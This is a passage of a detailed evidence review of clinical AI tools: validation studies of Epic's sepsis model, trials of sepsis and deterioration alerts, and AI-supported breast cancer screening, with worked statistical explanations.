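Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The new model uses *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110 and, if so, whether the patient is over 70. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike in a simple weighted sum, a fast pulse can raise the predicted risk more in one kind of patient than in another.

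Epic also changed the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, it reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own past patients before using it. Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues work, did so with about 250,000 encounters. However, the model's inputs still include medicines given to the patient, so treatment can influence the score.

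### The test at four health systems

In February 2026, Andrew Wong, who was also the first author of the 2021 study, and colleagues published the first large test of version 2 across several health systems. The study covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The encounters took place between August 2023 and March 2025, just after each system switched to version 2. All four had tuned the model to their own patients. Staff saw version 2's alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same encounters.

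Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. To compare false alarms fairly, the researchers used the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, version 2's PPV was 13% to 26%, roughly double version 1's 7% to 14%.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
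|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded under the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

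Michigan's PPV follows from the other figures in its column:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876, or about 13%

In 1,000 encounters, 41 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them and miss 16, and it would flag 163 patients without sepsis. MetroHealth's model had the highest AUROC of the four, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

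A hospital can't copy another's threshold settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the cases at Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have missed more sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues warn that the score is not a percentage risk, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

The *first-hour rule* concerns patients who have just arrived, because Epic found that scores in the first hour were unreliable without the results of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The researchers therefore discarded such scores and excluded patients who met the sepsis definition within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those patients counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would fall from 60% to about 42%. Whether to count them is debatable, because someone who is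 already septic on arrival needs treatment more than a prediction. But a hospital that expects the software to monitor everyone in its emergency department should know about this gap.

### How large is the improvement?

Comparing version 1's AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 study with version 2's 0.92 at MetroHealth would exaggerate the progress. The newer test included everyone who came to the emergency department, and many of them had minor problems and soon went home. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained wrist below one with pneumonia, and every such pair raises the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, where 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. This may be one reason why version 2 did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, as version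 1 did in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Version 2 clearly beat the first version when both were tested on the same encounters, which is the fairer comparison. It had two advantages, because each hospital had tuned it to local patients and Epic had trained it on the definition of sepsis that the researchers used to test it. The definition probably explains little of the gain, because Dutta and colleagues also got good results under two other definitions, with an AUROC of 0.94 for the quality-measure rule and 0.85 for a public-health one. Wong and colleagues could not tell how much the tuning contributed, because no site used the model without it.

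The lead times may also overstate how much useful warning version 2 gave. Among patients it correctly flagged, the first high score came a median of 1.9 hours before sepsis onset at Emory and 10.3 hours before onset at Oregon. But a quarter of these patients at Oregon had passed the threshold more than 81 hours before onset. An alert that early may reflect a frail patient who is likely to deteriorate at some point, and a doctor who examined the patient immediately might have found no sign of sepsis.

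Sepsis-3 onset may also be later than doctors would want to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Sepsis is easier to spot in a short case account than on a busy ward, so the model's lead over clinicians' actual actions is a more useful measure. For patients whom version 2 correctly flagged, Wong and colleagues found a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. That could be long enough to matter, but they did not measure whether it affected survival.

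### Does version 2 still depend on doctors' suspicions?

Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis with the cut-off moved earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 2's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80 at Michigan and by 0.01 to 0.03 at the other sites. Version 1's AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 at the same university. The two studies used different definitions and included different patients, but a contrast this large suggests that Epic removed most of the leakage.

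Dutta and colleagues also concluded that version 2's accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment. Their result for Sepsis-3 is less reassuring. They dated onset from the first culture or antibiotic and had already discarded all scores after onset, so removing the scores that followed an order for cultures or antibiotics could hardly change anything. In the informative test, which counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision across all thresholds rose at the same time, so the overall effect is hard to judge, but the model still did much better than guessing.

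Sepsis-3 also depends on clinicians' judgement, because a patient meets it only if someone takes a culture and gives antibiotics. If nobody suspects an infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and any alert counts as false. The tests of version 2 therefore can't show whether it finds patients with sepsis that doctors would miss altogether. Epic said it had built the original model for those patients.

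Live alerts can also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, a patient whose organs are failing from another cause may then meet Sepsis-3, and the alert will count as correct. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk. They found that the sepsis rate at the four systems had not changed after the switch, and noted that staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. In the Mass General Brigham test, staff never saw the scores, which avoids the problem, and the AUROC was similar at 0.89.

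### One score per patient or one per prediction?

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days gets nearly 300. Researchers usually take each patient's highest score and check whether it was above the threshold, which is called *per-patient* scoring. In *per-prediction* scoring, they check at regular points during the stay whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as eight hours.

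In a June preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations. The model ran silently, without alerting clinicians, and the hospitals had not tuned this general version of the software to their own patients. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

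The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when scored per patient, or about six false alerts for each true one. When scored per prediction, its AUROC was 0.62 and its PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

A simplified example with one score an hour shows where the difference comes from. A patient arrives at midnight and develops sepsis at 11 pm. The score is above 25 from 2 am to 5 am, drops, and is above 25 again from 8 pm to 10 pm. Tuttle and colleagues' per-patient method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so this patient counts as one success. The per-prediction method counts the four early-morning alerts as false, because sepsis does not follow within eight hours, and the three evening alerts as true. It also counts five misses, one for each hour from 3 pm to 7 pm, because the score is low and sepsis is at most eight hours away.

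The per-patient method therefore uses hindsight. Researchers know when the sepsis began and look for a high score just before it, but a nurse using the model doesn't know when sepsis will begin. The method also doesn't count false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. Short stays make the model look more accurate too. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them, whereas the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days. Long stays without sepsis have the opposite effect, because a patient who stays for a week has many chances to reach a high score. Tuttle and colleagues argue that, on balance, the method makes the model look better than it is.

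Simulated muting made the results even worse. Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it fires so that staff don't get repeated warnings. With eight hours of silence after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. If the patient in the example had developed sepsis at 11 am, the 2 am alert would have counted as false because it came nine hours earlier. It would also have silenced the system until 10 am, leaving one hour for a useful warning. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, so muting tends to silence the system for the people who most need it.

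Wong and colleagues, by contrast, recommend muting. In their data, muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. The disagreement is partly about what staff do after an alert. If a nurse looks at the patient at 2 am, finds nothing and moves on, the alert is wasted and muting further alerts is dangerous. If the nurse instead puts the patient on a watchlist and checks every hour, the same alert may lead someone to notice the sepsis in time. Per-patient scoring therefore suits alerts used for a watchlist, while per-prediction scoring suits alerts that require immediate action.

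The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is also much larger than other researchers have found for tuned versions of the model.

| Test | Tuned to local data | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (8 hours ahead) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (8 hours ahead) |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 (4 hours ahead) |

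Tuning may account for some of the gap, and the way the AUROC was calculated probably accounts for some too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared each patient only with others who had been in hospital equally long. By the second day, the people with minor problems have gone home, and the patients who remain are harder to tell apart. Nobody has run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients with the same method, so 0.62 is best read as the result of one demanding test of the untuned model.

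The studies agree that false alerts are common. At the four health systems, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. That calculation includes a new alert every 15 minutes, which no hospital would send to its staff. Over the whole hospital stay, staff would need to assess four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

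False alarms mostly affect the care of older people. More than half of the sepsis cases in Tuttle and colleagues' study were in patients over 69, but the model's AUROC in that group was 0.75, and it flagged almost a third of those without sepsis. In patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of the cases.

### Which version hospitals use

In August 2025, three years after the release of version 2, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, used version 2. In May, 125 organisations had used version 1 and 78 had used version 2, so customers were switching slowly. The work of installing version 2 may be one reason. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match the model's inputs to their own records and train it on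 past patients.

Epic now points to version 2 when researchers criticise its sepsis alerts. In 2026 a spokesperson told TechTarget that a critical review of the evidence had relied largely on studies of the company's first-generation models, and that the test at four health systems had independently validated the current one. The test supports the claim that version 2 ranks patients better than version 1, but only for hospitals that have tuned version 2. The studies from Michigan and Houston are still the relevant evidence for organisations that run version 1.

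## Do sepsis and deterioration alerts improve patients' survival?

Some alerts probably improve survival. In randomised trials, fewer patients died when hospitals used a simple rule for spotting sepsis, a score based on nurses' record-keeping, or a program that reads heart tracings. The evidence for two well-known AI sepsis alerts, TREWS and COMPOSER, comes from non-randomised studies and is weaker than it appears from the published percentages. A score's accuracy also has not reliably predicted whether patients benefited.

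### From an alert to a life saved

An alert can save a patient only if staff see it, believe it and treat the patient sooner than they otherwise would have, and if the earlier treatment helps.

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and 12 of them would die without the alert. The alert flags 60, but doctors are already treating 30 of those. Staff respond in time to 20 of the other 30. If these 20 are as ill as the rest, two or three of them would have died, so the alert could prevent at most that many of the 12 deaths, even if earlier treatment always worked.

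How often staff respond to sepsis alerts varies widely between hospitals. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. Staff responded far more often to TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting, which makes alerts easier to believe but gives clinicians less warning.

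### Why prompt and slow responders are hard to compare

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%).

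TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison. The study therefore compares quick responses with slow ones, and it can't show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

Clinicians may also respond faster to patients who were more likely to survive anyway. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect on survival. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 flagged patients, half have obvious sepsis, and 12% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, such as drowsiness in someone with heart failure, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases but only 40% of the confusing ones.

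| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 200 patients, 24 deaths |
| Confusing illness | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| Death rate | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The gap is 3.3 points, as large as the one in the TREWS study, even though prompt confirmation saved nobody in this example. This is called *confounding*, which means that the groups differ in something else that affects survival. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but adjustment can't remove differences that the records don't capture, such as how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the ward was. Confounding can also hide a benefit. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, prompt responses will seem less useful than they are.

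The size of the effect is another reason for caution. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that antibiotics arrived about 1.8 hours sooner when staff dealt with an alert promptly. If each hour of delay raised deaths by 4%, as in the association mentioned earlier, 1.8 hours would account for a fall of about 7%. Prompt confirmation may also have led to fluids and closer monitoring, which could explain the rest of the fall, but so could confounding.

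Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. Other accounts have been less careful. Scientific American reported that the results suggested TREWS had reduced mortality, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* still cites the study as a trial that showed fewer sepsis deaths.

### COMPOSER and the deaths that didn't happen

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis every hour. If a patient's data differ too much from its training data, it labels the case indeterminate and raises no alert, which reduces false alarms. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, and the nurse had to choose a response. Nurses said they would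 notify a doctor immediately for more than half of the alerts, and left only about 6% unanswered. The average nurse received fewer than two alerts a month.

The share of patients with sepsis who died in hospital fell from 10.3% of 5,065 in the two years before COMPOSER's launch to 9.5% of 1,152 in the five months afterwards. Chance could easily produce a fall of 0.8 percentage points in groups of this size. The published reduction of 1.9 points comes from a statistical model fitted to the earlier months, which predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The actual rate was just below the prediction's range of 9.8% to 13.0%.

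More than half of the claimed benefit is therefore a predicted rise in deaths that did not occur. The prediction may be right, because most of the months after the launch were in winter, when sepsis kills more people, and the model allowed for the season, crowding and patients' other illnesses. But Boussina and colleagues could not check it against an emergency department without COMPOSER in the same months. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

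The changes in treatment were small. The share of patients who received every step of the recommended sepsis care was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%, and the share who received antibiotics on time was 84.6%, compared with a predicted 82.8%. Among 1,152 patients, the antibiotic difference amounts to at most about 21 more people treated on time, yet the team estimated that 22 more people survived. On-time antibiotics could explain that estimate only if they saved almost every extra patient who received them. Some patients may have benefited from fluids, or from getting antibiotics earlier within the permitted time. The hospitals had also spent six months preparing and training staff, which may have improved care by itself.

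Taj and colleagues rated this study at moderate risk of bias. It is the stronger of the two studies because its result doesn't depend on which patients got a quick response. Boussina and colleagues called for randomised trials and noted that they had not examined harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert. Pooling gives a more precise estimate than a single study, but it doesn't remove any bias the studies share.

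### A simple rule in 45 wards

The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert, the SCREEN trial, used no AI. It tested qSOFA, a rule that triggers an alert when a patient has at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which introduced the alert in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The trial used a stepped-wedge design. The software first ran silently in all the wards, and the team then made its alerts visible in five more wards every two months, in random order.

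Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). In the 12 hours after an alert, staff were also 30% more likely to measure lactate and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

However, patients on wards with visible alerts had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. They had fewer infections with drug-resistant bacteria, although *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists such infections among the feared side effects of screening.

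The trial also ran through the first waves of COVID-19, so the result depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the alerts from the changing effects of the pandemic. It is still better evidence on survival than there is for either TREWS or COMPOSER. The trial compared the alerts with no visible alert, so it doesn't show whether an AI model would have saved more patients than the rule did.

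### How a weak predictor can speed up treatment

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model predicted sepsis no better than chance in Michigan when researchers counted only scores from before doctors' first orders. But a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland found that showing its alerts sped up treatment. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned emergency patients to have their alerts shown or hidden. Visible alerts went to the doctor and triggered a message to a pharmacist.

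The analysis covered 598 patients with sepsis, 285 with visible alerts and 313 without. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients with visible alerts spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those without. Taj and colleagues rated the trial at low risk of bias.

Days alive and out of hospital is a patient outcome, but it can improve when patients go home sooner, even if no more of them survive. The trial was far too small to show whether deaths fell. If 10% of patients died under usual care, the death rate would have to drop to about 4% for a trial with 300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

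The accuracy tests and the trial measured different things. An alert triggered by a doctor's own antibiotic order has no value as a prediction, but it may prompt a pharmacist who didn't know the doctor suspected sepsis to prepare the drug at once instead of 40 minutes later. Much of the delay in treating sepsis can come after someone suspects it, and an alert that only passes on a doctor's suspicion to a colleague can shorten that delay. In a statement from Case Western Reserve University, Tarabichi similarly argued that earlier studies had assessed the score in isolation and not as hospitals would use it.

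He has a good case, but the trial tested the score and the pharmacist's message together. A message triggered by a simple rule might have worked just as well. A weak predictor also gives staff many false alerts to deal with, and the average time to antibiotics doesn't reflect that extra work.

A trial in a Thai emergency department comes closer to isolating the value of a better prediction. It compared shifts that used a machine-learning alert with shifts that used a conventional rule-based one, and included 574 patients with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.93, well above those of the standard rules. With the model, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% under the rule-based alert. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the model, at 46 minutes compared with 50. Staff were already quick, which left little time to save. Taj and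 colleagues had some concerns about bias, partly because the two groups of shifts ended up unequal in size.

### Warning of deterioration from any cause

Hospitals also use scores that warn of deterioration from any cause, so internal bleeding or a failing heart should set off an alert too. These alerts often go to a *rapid response team*, a group with intensive-care skills that visits patients on ordinary wards.

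*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six such scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. Three scores were commercial AI products, and the others were free point systems that a nurse can work out on paper. The PPVs and warning times below are for a high-risk threshold at which every score had a specificity of about 98%.

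| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.90 | 23.3% | 11 |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.83 | 15.8% | 6 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.83 | 19.1% | 8 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.83 | 16.6% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.81 | 14.5% | 1 |
| MEWS | Points | 0.76 | 16.9% | 5 |

eCART did best, but two of the researchers hold patents on it and one has a stake in AgileMD, the company that sells it. The team also calculated eCART afterwards from stored records, while staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during care. If staff respond to a visible score and prevent a crisis, the score appears to have raised a false alarm. The poor result for Epic's index may not apply everywhere either, because in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt it appeared to do better than NEWS.

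Despite its low ranking, the Epic Deterioration Index was evaluated in one of the most favourable outcome studies. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues (2026) of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals began to alert rapid response teams automatically when a patient's score reached the highest-risk category. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

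The odds of death fell by about 24% based on the raw percentages and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. The adjustment may have missed other differences between the two periods. The hospitals had also trained staff and revised the alerts, and the researchers credit the whole programme rather than the algorithm alone. The choice of who received the alerts may have mattered a good deal. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the hospitals had chosen to alert the rapid response team, whose job was to respond, instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

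Kaiser Permanente made a similar choice with its Advance Alert Monitor, which Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied at 19 hospitals. Specially trained nurses reviewed the scores remotely and called the hospital's team if they were worried. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower at hospitals that had the programme than at those still waiting for it. This comparison has an advantage over the New Jersey study because it includes hospitals without the programme during the same period. But hospitals did not join in random order, and those with better staffing may have gone first. Edelson and colleagues add that the Kaiser researchers did not show that the process of care improved, so it is unclear how the programme would have saved lives.

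### Is a call for help a success or a failure?

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a Stanford study of 9,938 patients on general medical wards, used a design that gets closer to randomisation. The design, *regression discontinuity*, compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. In this study, an Epic Deterioration Index above the threshold alerted both nurses and doctors. A patient who scores 66 is about as ill as one who scores 64, but with a threshold of 65 only the first sets off an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore likely to come from the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the very ill.

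The alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest). This effect is large, but its meaning is unclear because the Stanford researchers counted a rapid response call as a bad result, whereas the New Jersey programme was supposed to work by prompting more of them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* likewise presents a 43% higher chance of escalated care as a benefit of its alerts, alongside fewer deaths. More calls could mean that staff are noticing trouble sooner, and fewer could mean that they are preventing it, so only data on deaths or lasting harm can show which explanation is right.

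### Randomised trials that counted deaths

The CONCERN trial measured deaths. CONCERN is a machine-learning score that uses nurses' record-keeping to estimate how worried they are about a patient. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* explains that the software treats patterns in nurses' notes as signs that they are watching a patient more closely. For example, a nurse may check a patient's pulse more often than scheduled because something seems wrong, even if the readings are still normal.

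*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reported a cluster-randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the score and 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death per 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was about 36% lower. Stays were also shorter, but unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. Those transfers would have counted against the system under Stanford's measure.

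Like version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, CONCERN relies on clinicians' suspicions, but it passes nurses' suspicions to doctors who may not know about them. Its success is a reason to ask who will learn something new from an alert, as well as how early the alert fires.

In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 hospital patients individually. A program read each patient's electrocardiogram and, in the alert group, warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The benefit was mainly among patients the program had classed as high-risk, whose hazard of death (the rate at which they died) was 31% lower with alerts. Taj and colleagues treat this concentration in one subgroup as a reason for caution, but it is also what a working alert should produce, because doctors received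 no warning about the other patients.

Taj and colleagues concluded that most of the evidence for lower mortality was not randomised, but the nine studies they reviewed do not include CONCERN, and they excluded rule-based alerts such as the one in SCREEN. Together, the three trials are stronger evidence that alerts can save lives. None of them tested TREWS, COMPOSER or version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model.

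## Does AI improve breast and bowel cancer screening?

AI helps radiologists find more breast cancers in screening programmes where two radiologists normally read every scan. In a large Swedish trial, it also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial's most repeated result, a 12% fall in cancers that appear between screening rounds, could easily be due to chance. AI also helps doctors find more of the growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents deaths from either cancer.

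Screening looks for disease in people who feel well, and few of them have it. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found five or six cancers in every 1,000 women. When a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the clinic *recalls* the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy (removing a sample of tissue). A system that helps find one more cancer per 1,000 women may still do harm if it also leads clinics to recall dozens of healthy women.

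### The first computer aids for mammograms

The FDA approved *computer-aided detection* (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed further tests. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) describe how its use grew in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. In 2001, US radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

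The early evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) came mostly from laboratory tests of whether the software marked known cancers on selected mammograms. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, they found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately with CAD and detected invasive cancer no more often. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%.

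These radiologists were new to the software and still using film, which could have limited CAD's benefit. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 of which radiologists had read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

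Radiologists found more *ductal carcinoma in situ* with CAD than without it (1.2 cases per 1,000 women compared with 0.9). In this condition, abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous.

Among the radiologists who worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup result, but they cite an earlier experiment that suggests a cause. In it, radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had not marked it.

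False marks were the larger problem. Lehman and colleagues wrote that, even on the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer but would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Having to dismiss that many marks could cause alert fatigue.

Both studies were observational and examined whether CAD helps a radiologist who works alone, as is usual in the United States. European programmes generally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the software could replace one of them. A randomised trial of this substitution, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

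### How the Swedish trial used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a newer kind of software in a similar role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

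MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, MASAI does not show what would happen if software read some of them alone.

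About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist and the rest to two, so every 100 women needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200. That 45% reduction is close to the reported 44%, so the saving in readings follows from the sorting rule. The saving in hours could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the AI's marks speed radiologists up or slow them down.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
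|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%; Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller rise, from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000, which just missed statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women were recalled. In the US studies, CAD had never increased the number of cancers found without also increasing recalls of healthy women.

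### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

Software could help radiologists find more cancers overall but lead them to overlook the dangerous ones, so the main outcome of MASAI was the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

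There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 women in the other group. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, or 1.20 times the usual rate. The top of the confidence interval is 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The trial did not show a reduction in interval cancers, because the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

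These counts are weak evidence of a fall in interval cancers. If AI made no difference, and each of the 175 cancers was equally likely to occur in either group, a split at least as uneven as 82 to 93 would still occur about 45% of the time.

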